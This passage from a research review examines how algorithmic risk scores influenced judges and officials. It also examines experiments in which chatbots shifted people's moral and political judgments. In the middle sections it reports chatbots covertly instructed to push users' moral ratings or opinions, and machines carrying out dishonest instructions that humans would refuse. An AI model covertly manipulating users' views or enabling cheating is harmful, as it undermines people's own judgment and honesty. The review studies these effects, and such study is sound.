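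### AI systems that apply or draft rules

Newer systems may be harder to compare with the law. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, describes understaffed American state agencies experimenting with AI in benefits administration. One agency claimed that its system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules". In Colorado, an auditor could look up the faulty asset limit in the code. But if a system has learned its rules from examples, there may be no written version to check, and the auditor would have to test it on many invented applicants. The agency's claim does not show how accurately the system learned the rules, or whether it changed any of them.

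Private companies also sell AI tools for interpreting regulations. Norm Ai, for example, offers AI agents that review financial firms' marketing material for compliance. If many firms relied on the same product, regulators might come to accept its reading of a vague rule, as judges accepted grievance procedures. Most public information about these products comes from their sellers. No study appears to have found a court or regulator that changed its interpretation of a rule because of such a product.

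Governments could avoid some translation errors by publishing an official version of a rule in code alongside its text, an approach called Rules as Code. The research project COHUBICOL notes that there is no settled agreement on what the term covers or what the approach should achieve. It also cautions against reducing legal rules to technical instructions, because the written form of law helps people interpret and contest it.

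Writing the code early can also change the text of the law. If a draft law gives help to people who have "recently" lost their jobs, a programmer will ask how many days that means. The drafters might write 90 days into the law to make the code work. Everyone could then see and debate the limit, which is better than having a contractor choose it in private. But a caseworker could no longer make an exception for someone who lost her job 91 days ago.

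Plans to have language models draft or review regulations have attracted more attention, but there is little evidence yet of their effects. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to help write and amend laws, which it said could make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. A leaked presentation from the US Department of Government Efficiency, dated July 2025, proposed using an AI tool to help eliminate half of about 200,000 federal regulations. According to the presentation, the tool had already made decisions on more than 1,000 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks. In January 2026 the press reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations and had already used it on an unpublished aviation rule.

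Of these examples, only the housing review and the aviation draft involve work that officials reportedly did. Neither is evidence that a model changed a regulation in force. An agency can reject a tool's recommendations, and American agencies usually have to publish a proposal and consider public comments before they adopt or repeal a rule.

There is stronger evidence of an effect on legal text in Ohio. State officials say a text-analysis tool, in use since before chatbots were widespread, helped them remove 2.2 million words from the state's administrative code. Much of the deleted text was outdated or repetitive, so the word count does not show how much anyone's obligations changed. To trace a new obligation to a language model, researchers would need the model's draft, a record of what officials changed, and the final rule. Agencies routinely publish only the final rule.

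## Field studies of judges who receive algorithmic risk scores

In Colorado and Australia, welfare software worked out who was eligible or in debt, and officials mostly passed on the result. American criminal courts usually leave the decision to a judge, who first receives a risk assessment, a score estimating the chance that a defendant will miss court or reoffend. Researchers can therefore compare judges' decisions with and without a score, and look for signs that judges have adopted the priorities built into it. Most of these scores come from simple checklists that predate current AI.

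### How a checklist scores a defendant

After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and on what conditions. A common condition is money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the checklist that Kentucky used from March 2011 to June 2013. A court officer answered yes-or-no questions, added up the points and told the judge by phone whether the defendant's risk was low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). The example below uses topics from Kentucky's list, but the points are invented.

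| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Has the defendant missed court before? | Yes | 4 |
| Is another case pending? | Yes | 5 |
| Is the charge a serious felony? | No | 0 |
| Does the defendant lack a verified local address? | Yes | 2 |
| Does the defendant lack a means of support? | Yes | 2 |
| Total | | 13 |

A defendant with 13 points is rated moderate risk, and one more point would make the rating high. The judge hears only the level, which is the same for a defendant with 6 points.

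The checklist encodes a norm about which outcomes count by predicting whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again and leaving out the harm jail might do to the defendant, such as the loss of a job or a home. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 counties use, instead gives separate scores for missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime, based on age and criminal history.

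The cut-offs contain another norm. In June 2011 Kentucky began recommending release without money bail in all cases of low or moderate risk (a score below 14), which were 90 per cent of the total. Judges had previously granted it in only 32 per cent. Albright calculates that recommending it only for scores below 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Kentucky could have used either cut-off with the same predictions, so in choosing 14 it expressed a view that judges should be more lenient.

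### Kentucky's recommendation to release

The 2011 law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously been free to ignore. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that under Kentucky's risk assessment law, judges at first set money bail much less often but released only slightly more people. Both changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to only 37 per cent of defendants with low or moderate risk.

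Albright used the same law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Judges already heard the risk levels in most cases, so the law mainly added advice on how to act on them. In about 131,000 cases, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31 per cent. It barely changed for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation.

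Some of that increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels and now had to hear them. To test this, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off between "moderate" and "high" risk. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. But the gap was already 6.5 points before the law, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" and because defendants above the cut-off more often had felony convictions. The recommendation therefore accounts for at most the remaining 6.2 points. If we allow for the roughly one in five cases in which judges had not previously used the risk levels, the effect could be as small as 4.6 points. Since 16 per cent of defendants just above the cut-off were released without money bail, even 4.6 points is an increase of nearly 30 per cent.

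The recommendation also affected cases in which the score gave judges almost no new information. Judges hardly needed a checklist to see that people arrested for minor offences with no risk factors were low-risk, yet the share of these defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. Albright's estimates average over the first two years, so they do not contradict Stevenson's finding that the change wore off.

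### Virginia's judges and young defendants

Virginia introduced risk scores into felony sentencing statewide in 2002. It had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders, and wanted to make room in its prisons by diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders to probation or another lighter punishment. Its sentencing commission built a checklist to predict who would be convicted of another felony within three years, and set the cut-off so that the lowest-scoring quarter of offenders would qualify. Because the cut-off came from a target for prison space, nobody had to decide what chance of reoffending was acceptable.

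When a defendant scored below the cut-off, the judge saw a ticked box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Diversion then counted as complying with the state's voluntary sentencing guidelines, which gave the score a formal place in the law. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the score influenced sentences. Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the defendants the tool recommended for diversion.

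Overall, nonviolent offenders were as likely to be locked up as before. Judges had become more lenient with defendants who got the recommendation and stricter with those who did not, even though the policy was meant only to reduce sentences. The study found no reliable sign that reoffending fell. Its later version, by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also found no detectable reduction in incarceration or gain in public safety.

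Judges departed from the score most clearly on age. Young people reoffend more, so the checklist gave them higher scores. American law has traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people are seen as more impulsive and less to blame. Among defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23. Introducing the tool still raised this group's chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with 15 points in a simulation in which judges followed it completely.

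Judges could also depart from the score in less defensible ways. The checklist did not include race, and racial gaps in sentencing did not detectably change statewide. But in the courts that seemed to respond most to the cut-off, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17 per cent relative to white defendants', partly because judges there were more often lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with high-scoring Black defendants.

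The score's influence was strongest in its first two years. In most later periods, Stevenson and Doleac found no statistically detectable jump in sentences at the cut-off, although the tool was still in use. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted gradually fell from 45–50 per cent to 35–40 per cent. Prosecutors may have contributed to these patterns, because most felony convictions in Virginia follow a guilty plea and prosecutors negotiate many of the sentences.

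Many judges were not familiar enough with the checklist to absorb its reasoning. In a survey cited in Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018), only 29 per cent of Virginia judges called themselves "very familiar" with it, and 22 per cent were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. One judge told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics," when explaining why he or she did not rely on such predictions.

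Judges override human advice too. According to Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk*, a federal judge found that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations by the county's pretrial staff as much as 66 per cent of the time. Low compliance among Virginia's judges may therefore result as much from their independence as from any distrust of formulas.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

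The Kentucky and Virginia studies infer the effect of a score from changes in the law and from cut-offs. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether the judge received the score. Court staff calculated the PSA for every arrested person but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The printout included a recommendation either to require cash bail or to accept a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court.

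The first results covered 1,891 cases. The judge accepted a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without the score and in 705 of the 948 cases with it, so the overall rate was almost the same. The researchers found suggestive evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

Some individual decisions changed even though the totals matched. Staff calculated a recommendation even when they withheld it from the judge, so Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues could count how often the judge departed from it in each group (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024).

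| PSA recommendation | Departures when the judge did not see it | Departures when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (56.7%) | 162 of 335 (48.4%) |
| All cases | 284 of 943 (30.1%) | 232 of 948 (24.5%) |

Seeing the recommendation increased the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, a statistically significant change. The judge moved towards cash bail in some cases and away from it in others, so the total number of cash bail decisions did not change. The judge became no better at distinguishing defendants who would miss court or reoffend from those who would not. The judge also outperformed the recommendations, which called for cash bail too often.

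Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model as a replacement for the judge, and it classified defendants less accurately than the judge did. The model was available by 2024, and the result does not show how a judge would respond to a language model's advice. Research published since then has mostly examined older tools. Albright's 2025 paper, for example, uses bail decisions from 2011 to 2013.

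A newer trial tests the PSA in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (2026) explains that judges there make the first release decision from paper files, without a hearing, and log it in an online system. The researchers obtained the police affidavits and other documents that the judges read. In Dane County, lawyers sometimes gave the judge information in court that the researchers did not have, so the Utah data should show more clearly what a score adds.

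### Following a score or sharing its standard

A judge can follow a recommendation without agreeing with the norm behind it. Suppose a judge releases 30 per cent of one group of defendants, and 45 per cent after a tool begins recommending release. If the court then withdraws the tool, the judge was only following it if the rate returns to 30 per cent, but has probably adopted a more lenient standard if the rate stays at 45 per cent. Researchers can also look at cases the tool does not cover, since a judge who has changed standards should apply the new one there too.

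The Dane County trial comes close to the second test, since the judge saw no score in half the cases. But *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) points out that the design assumes the decisions are independent of each other. Only one judge took part, and after seeing the score in many cases, that judge might have started to guess it in the rest.

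Suppose, with invented figures, that the judge accepted signature bonds in 60 per cent of cases before the trial, learned from the PSA to be more lenient, and then accepted them in 75 per cent of all cases. The trial would find no difference between even and odd case numbers, because the judge had become more lenient in both groups. Researchers could detect the change only by comparing decisions made without a score during the trial to decisions from before it. Raji and Liu also raise the possibility that a judge who sees a score in only half of cases may ignore it to stay consistent. The trial would then underestimate the effect of giving judges a score in every case.

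The Virginia study has a related problem. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for a risk score with others who were not. If the checklist had also changed how judges thought about ineligible defendants, the comparison would have missed that part of its influence.

The closest thing to a test of removing a risk tool involves immigration officers rather than judges. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses risk assessment software to help officers decide whether to detain people. Until June 2017 the software could recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release option. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that actual releases fell by about half, from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent. If officers had adopted the software's earlier standard for release,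 they could have kept applying it by overriding the new recommendations, but they overrode them only slightly more often than before. When officers did order release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

This suggests that officers were following the software and had not adopted its earlier standard as their own. They had never fully accepted that standard, since they had overridden well over half of the software's release recommendations. ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds at the same time, which may explain some of the fall. Officers answer to the agency that wrote the software, whereas judges are independent and might keep a standard they had learned.

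In an experiment published in 2021, Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested whether seeing a risk score changes how much weight people give to risk. Members of the public made simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans. Those who saw a score corrected their predictions, but they also reacted more strongly to differences in risk in the pretrial task and became more cautious about lending in the loan task. A score can therefore shift the balance between avoiding risk and other aims, such as protecting a defendant's liberty or meeting a borrower's need. However, the participants were not officials, and they had the score in front of them when they decided, so the experiment does not show whether the shift would last after the score was removed.

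The fading effects in Kentucky and Virginia are the best evidence that the recommendations did not change judges' standards. Judges in both states drifted back towards their old practice while the recommendations were still in force, which is hard to explain if they had come to agree with the recommendations. Reviewing courts have not required judges to agree with risk scores either. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing but not to treat it as decisive.

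### Scores as protection from blame

Judges who do not share a score's standard may still use it to protect themselves. A judge can face public anger for releasing someone who then commits a serious crime, but runs much less risk by jailing someone unnecessarily, because nobody can observe that the person would have stayed out of trouble. Judges in Virginia described this imbalance to Stevenson and Doleac, and several said that a low score made them more comfortable with leniency.

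Albright's model shows how a recommendation could change a judge's decision without changing the judge's estimate of the risk. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has an 8 per cent chance of missing court or reoffending if released. The judge counts the blame for such a mistake as a loss of 100 and the harm of jailing someone as a loss of 10. Money bail has an even chance of keeping this defendant in jail, so its expected loss is 5. The expected loss from release is 8, so the judge sets bail. If following the recommendation halves the blame, the expected loss from release falls to 4 and the judge releases the defendant.

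This would explain why recommendations mattered in Kentucky even for defendants who were obviously low-risk. But Albright inferred the role of blame from judges' decisions and did not measure it. Judges may also have respected the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing.

The effect of Virginia's separate score for sex offenders is harder to explain in those ways. The score could only lengthen the sentences that the guidelines recommended, by raising the upper limit for people with high scores. After it was introduced, however, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24 per cent. Obedience to the policy cannot explain these reductions. Stevenson and Doleac think it more likely that a low score shielded judges from blame for leniency in cases where the public would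 normally punish them for it.

The wish to avoid blame cannot explain everything judges did with the scores. The Dane County judge saw a recommendation for cash bail in 335 cases and accepted a signature bond in 162 of them. Virginia judges diverted young defendants whose scores were too high for a diversion recommendation. In both places, a later crime would have looked worse because the judge had disregarded a warning. The judges must have had other reasons for taking that risk, and in Virginia the most plausible is the traditional view that young people are less culpable.

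Voters could still judge officials by a risk score, whatever the officials think of it. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to commit a lethal crime. Critics said, among other things, that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. Mock jurors react similarly to radiologists who overrule a correct AI flag, and doctors may fear the same reaction from investigators when they prescribe to a patient with a high score. If officials expect such criticism, a high score can make release harder to defend even where the law leaves the choice entirely to the judge.

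## Experiments and surveys on moral judgment and social expectations

Voters who criticise an official for disregarding a risk score are applying a social standard, whatever the law allows. Psychologists divide such standards into descriptive norms, which are what people in a group usually do, and injunctive norms, which are what they approve or disapprove of. The two can differ, as they would if most workers in an office used a chatbot to write condolence letters but thought it wrong. The injunctive norm would change only if they stopped objecting or began to think less of colleagues who wrote the letters themselves.

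Norms encoded in AI systems affect moral standards only if they change injunctive norms, which are people's shared views of what others ought to do. Common behaviour can help change these views. In Jaeger's negligence experiment, for example, participants blamed a defendant more for skipping a precaution that most people took.

### How technology changes moral beliefs

In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) describe six ways technology changes what people believe to be good or right. They take no position on whether moral truth itself changes.

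| What technology changes | Example | Effect on moral beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The options people have | Ventilators keep a body alive after the brain has stopped working | Most ethicists accept using them to preserve organs for donation |
| The cost of a choice | Contraception greatly reduces the risk of unwanted pregnancy | Sex outside marriage loses much of its stigma |
| Whom people can relate to | Digital communication connects distant strangers | People extend moral concern to those strangers |
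| Expectations within a relationship | Phones and email make people reachable at all hours | People feel a duty to reply, or claim a right to switch off |
| The balance of power | Citizens can film the police | Officials face stronger demands for openness |
| How people see a situation | Ultrasound shows parents an image of the foetus | Parents may come to see the foetus as a patient |

The expectations that software may create in professional work most closely resemble those that mobile phones created. Someone who carries a mobile phone may have to explain why she missed a call while she was out, which a person with only a landline did not have to do. Similarly, a radiologist who can have software check a scan in seconds may have to explain why she did not, even if nobody has told her to use it. Such expectations can provoke resistance. Danaher and Sætra note that some countries have made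 it illegal for employers to expect replies to email outside working hours.

The six mechanisms do not predict the direction in which a particular technology will change moral norms. Some researchers credit washing machines and other appliances with freeing women to take paid work. Others argue that the machines raised expectations of cleanliness, so women stayed at home and did more laundry. Danaher and Sætra do not choose between these accounts. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to their paper, adds that a technology's effect also depends on the concepts people use to understand it. Its examples include "brain death", which gave people a way to think about a patient kept alive only by a ventilator.

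### Advice on sacrificing one life for five

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, tested whether people adopt a chatbot's opinion about right and wrong. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. They then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers and asked them to judge a version of the trolley problem. In the "bridge" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger into its path.

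When ChatGPT had argued for the sacrifice, 63 per cent of participants thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25 per cent when it had argued against. When the researchers attributed the same answers to an unnamed moral advisor, the figures were 72 and 17 per cent. Disclosing that the advice came from a chatbot may have weakened its influence somewhat, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Four in five participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but the judgments they said they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read.

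These percentages cover only the 767 people who could later identify both the advice and its source. If the advice had no effect on anyone else, the gap of 38 percentage points would shrink to about 16 across the whole sample. Every participant received advice, so the experiment cannot show how much either answer changed people's judgments. The researchers did not question participants again.

The same team repeated the bridge experiment in May 2023 with 1,269 people who passed the same checks. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a similar gap, with 70 per cent in favour of pushing after one answer and 27 per cent after the other. Among participants given only ChatGPT's recommendation, without its reasons, the figures were 77 and 23 per cent, so the reasons made no detectable difference.

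This makes it less likely that participants had learned a new moral principle. The researchers suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any advice that relieves them of the choice. Participants who followed ChatGPT also credited it with less moral authority than others credited to the moral advisor. When the advice came with reasons, the average ratings were 2.79 and 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* similarly reports that people are reluctant to accept a machine as a legitimate moral decision-maker. This reluctance evidently need not stop them from taking its advice.

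Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced them about as much as an expert's. But it had little effect on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions, and none when it recommended taking a smaller reward immediately. The trolley result may no longer describe ChatGPT, which by the time of the 2025 paper identified the trolley problem and no longer took a side. Krügel and colleagues had warned that a chatbot trained to handle famous dilemmas might still fail to identify ordinary ones.

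### Moral ratings two weeks after a conversation

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking with a chatbot has lasting effects on moral judgment. The 53 participants, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, had an average age of 23. They rated scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). They then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept the conversation off morality. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

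The table shows the average ratings given by the 47 people who returned after two weeks, for both the neutral conversations and the scenarios in which the chatbot argued for leniency.

| Conversation | Before | Immediately after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chatbot | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The persuasive chatbot's effect lasted two weeks but did not grow, although Teng and colleagues describe it as growing stronger. Ratings in the neutral condition also drifted down, and subtracting that drift leaves a drop of 0.47 points both immediately and two weeks later. Among the 26 people whom the chatbot also pushed towards strictness, average ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and stood at 4.67 after two weeks.

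The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, which makes these results harder to interpret. Someone who carelessly gives an unusually low rating will probably give a higher one next time, with or without a conversation. The neutral scenarios started near the middle, so they are a poor check on this tendency. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled it out as an explanation, but assigning the direction of persuasion at random would have been more convincing.

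Participants also said how severely the wrongdoer should be punished. The chatbot had a modest overall effect on these answers at first. Two weeks later this effect had disappeared, although participants whom the chatbot had pushed towards strictness did favour more punishment by then. Most participants had therefore changed their rating of an act without a matching change in how they wanted others to respond to it. An injunctive norm depends on that response at least as much as on the rating.

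### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A chatbot can also influence people who have not asked for its opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The others saw suggested sentences from GPT-3, an early language model, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Participants could accept the suggestions word by word or ignore them.

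Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people who used an AI writing assistant were twice as likely as those without it to write a paragraph that agreed with it. The paragraphs are weak evidence of what people believed, because the assistant had supplied some of the words and accepting them saved effort. A survey after the task is better evidence, and it also found that participants' opinions had moved towards the assistant's. But the researchers measured opinions only in the same session, so they could not tell whether the shift lasted.

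Jakesch and colleagues chose a topic on which few people have fixed views and made the model argue one side as strongly as they could. Because they were testing how much influence an opinionated assistant could have, the experiment does not measure the influence of an ordinary one. They were also concerned that a model might favour one opinion by accident, without its developers or users noticing.

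In a follow-up on more contentious topics, Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). The topics included the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions and standardised tests in education, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and Teng and colleagues note that this happened even when the researchers had warned participants that the assistant was biased.

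Doubts about a model's neutrality do seem to make people harder to persuade in open debate. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports another experiment, in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions over three rounds of conversation. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Someone in a debate knows that the other side is trying to persuade her and can discount its arguments, whereas a writer busy with her own argument may not treat a suggested sentence as persuasion. This could explain why suspicion reduced persuasion in the debate but a warning failed in the writing task, though the topics and methods also differed.

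### Habits that remain after the machine has gone

Other experiments trace bias from people to an AI system and back to people. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed participants groups of 12 faces and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy. At first, participants had a slight bias towards "sad", choosing it 52 per cent of the time, but the bias disappeared with practice. An AI system trained on such answers learned the initial bias and exaggerated it.

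New participants then judged 300 groups of faces. For each group, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and decided whether to change their own. They changed it in 33 per cent of the cases where the AI disagreed and almost never where it agreed. Working with the AI also made their judgments more biased. This is a complete feedback loop on a small scale, but people may defer to a machine more easily when judging faces than on moral questions.

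In an experiment described in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images of tissue samples in a simulated medical diagnosis, with recommendations from a fictitious AI that made systematic errors. When they later worked alone, they made the same kind of errors. A doctor's habits could change in this way without changing her view of what a careful doctor should do.

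Giving way on the road is closer to a social norm, because drivers depend on each other to do it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* reviews an experiment by Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles in a repeated coordination task. Steering assistance made them less likely to return each other's concessions, even after the researchers switched the assistance off. The participants had lost some practice in taking turns, but the norm itself would change only if other drivers also stopped expecting them to give way and stopped resenting it when they did not.

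Köbis and colleagues (2025) found that delegating a task to AI can increase dishonesty. Participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls. Most were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but many more cheated when they could give a machine a vague goal, such as maximising profit, without telling it to lie. They add that a machine may carry out dishonest instructions that a human agent would refuse.

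The participants seem to have kept the norm against lying and found a way to profit without feeling that they had broken it. If they had come to approve of lying, they could have lied when they reported the rolls themselves. In Danaher and Sætra's terms, the machine lowered the cost of a dishonest choice. Approval might follow if such cheating became common and nobody objected, but the experiments did not test that.

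### Changes in vocabulary

Language provides evidence on a much larger scale. Words that ChatGPT uses often, such as "delve", became more common in scientific writing after its release. This mainly shows that many authors used it to write or edit their text. Speech is better evidence of a change in people, and Yakura and colleagues found that these words also became more common in academic talks and podcasts. However, some speakers may have been reading scripts that a chatbot had drafted.

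People can start using the word "delve" without changing their opinions. Changes in vocabulary would be better evidence of moral change if the words expressed a judgment. For example, if people who used to call an unchecked scan "unlucky" began to call it "careless", they might be judging the doctor by a different standard. Researchers would still need to find out whether these people blamed the doctor more or had only changed their wording.

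### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models could reduce the variety of beliefs across a population. Models learn opinions from people, repeat them to users, and then learn again from the users they have influenced. The researchers call it "lock-in" when one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

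Their mathematical model contains one chatbot and N − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes her own imperfect observations and reports her view to the chatbot, which combines everyone's views. The users then adjust their beliefs in response. They double-count some evidence because they treat the chatbot's answer as independent, although it partly repeats what they told it earlier.

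The outcome depends on two weights. The chatbot gives weight λ₁ to each user's view, and each user gives weight λ₂ to the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. The group settles on a false belief when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so each round trip between the users and the chatbot multiplies the weight of old opinions by four. New observations add weight only at a steady rate, so early mistakes soon overwhelm later evidence. If both weights are 0.05, the product is 0.25, so old opinions fade and the group eventually finds the truth.

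Having millions of users helps a chatbot meet this condition only if it adds up all their confidence. If it averaged their views instead, giving each of the 100 users a weight of 0.01, the formula would reduce to λ₂ > 1, and beliefs would lock in only if people trusted the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust in each person's view tends to shrink as a group grows, and that fact-checking and other independent evidence can work against lock-in. The model suits factual questions better than moral ones, because nobody can measure whether an act is wrong and compare the result with the chatbot's answer.

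The researchers also used a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to simulate 100 people. The simulated people began with opinions taken from Reddit on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted a supposed expert, the same model summarising their own opinions. On all four topics, opinions ended up clustered near one end of the scale. The result illustrates the mechanism but does not show how strong it is in society, because no new evidence entered the simulation and real people differ from each other more than copies of one model do.

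Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, from general topics to specific ones. They scored the diversity of each collection of messages from 0, if its concepts were identical, to 1, if they were unrelated. The main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

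Diversity fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues then looked for sudden changes in the trend when the website switched to a new version of either model, because most other influences change more gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to less diversity after an update, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence.

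Even a clear fall in diversity would not show that people's moral views had converged. The measure records which subjects people raise, and two users who both ask about abortion may disagree completely. People may also discuss fewer moral subjects with a chatbot because they have started using it mainly for work. To test for lock-in, researchers would need to survey the same people, including some who do not use chatbots, about their moral views repeatedly over several years.

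### A survey that measured whether expectations last

A person who holds a moral standard applies it to similar cases, still holds it months later and disapproves of people who break it. A single answer to a trolley problem doesn't show whether someone does any of these things. Repeated surveys can test at least whether a new attitude lasts and extends to similar cases, as a study of privacy in the United States illustrates.

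American police generally need a warrant for a search, and surveillance counts as a search if it violates an expectation of privacy that society considers reasonable. Many judges and scholars have worried that this test is circular, because court rulings might shape the expectations on which later rulings depend. In 1979 the Supreme Court imagined the government announcing on television that it would enter homes without warrants. People might then stop expecting privacy at home, and the test would no longer protect them. AI systems could feed back into law in a similar way, with the systems rather than a government or court shaping people's expectations.

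*The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (Kugler and Strahilevitz, 2017) tested this theory using *Riley v. California*. On 25 June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling was clear, surprising and widely reported, so it had a good chance of changing expectations. The researchers surveyed a new sample of Americans on each of four occasions, about 4,100 people in all. Participants considered eight ways of searching a phone and eight physical searches. The physical searches served as a comparison because the ruling did not affect them.

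| Measure | Two weeks before | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation of privacy in phones (1–5) | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Share of phone searches thought to need a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Expectation of privacy in physical searches (1–5) | 2.31 | 2.41 | 2.34 | 2.40 |

Expectations about phones rose slightly after the ruling, but only among the 40 per cent of participants who said they had heard of it, and were back to their earlier level within a year. Expectations about physical searches did not change significantly. The first two surveys alone would have supported the theory that rulings shape expectations.

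At the end of the last three surveys, Kugler and Strahilevitz told participants what the court had decided and immediately asked about phones again. Among people who had not heard of the ruling, the average expectation of privacy rose from 2.83 to 3.67. This 0.84-point rise was four times the 0.21-point rise among the public in the week after the decision. Many of the AI experiments also present a message and ask for an opinion soon afterwards, so their results may overstate the message's effect in everyday life.

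The comparison with AI has limits, because a chatbot can repeat its advice every time someone asks, while a court ruling is in the news for a few days, and repetition might make a change last. The privacy surveys also found slower changes that the ruling does not explain. Over the two years, the expectation of privacy from facial recognition at public sports events fell from 2.67 to 2.47, and from police secretly switching on a laptop's camera from 4.03 to 3.75. Growing familiarity with the technology may be one reason, but the surveys did not test this.

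No comparable series of studies appears to track how AI changes what the public expects of doctors, drivers or colleagues. The closest evidence is the pair of chemotherapy experiments from 2020 and 2023, which gave no sign that Americans' expectations were rising. Kiviat's survey on the fairness of using personal data took place only once.

A useful survey would ask separately about descriptive and injunctive norms. It might ask each year whether most radiologists use AI to check scans, and whether a radiologist who does not use it deserves blame. It would also need to ask about a medical precaution that does not involve AI, in case people were becoming stricter with doctors in general. If the share who think most radiologists use AI rose from 30 to 80 per cent over five years, while the share who would blame one for not using it stayed at 20 per cent, the public would have noticed a change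 in medical practice without coming to see AI use as a moral duty.
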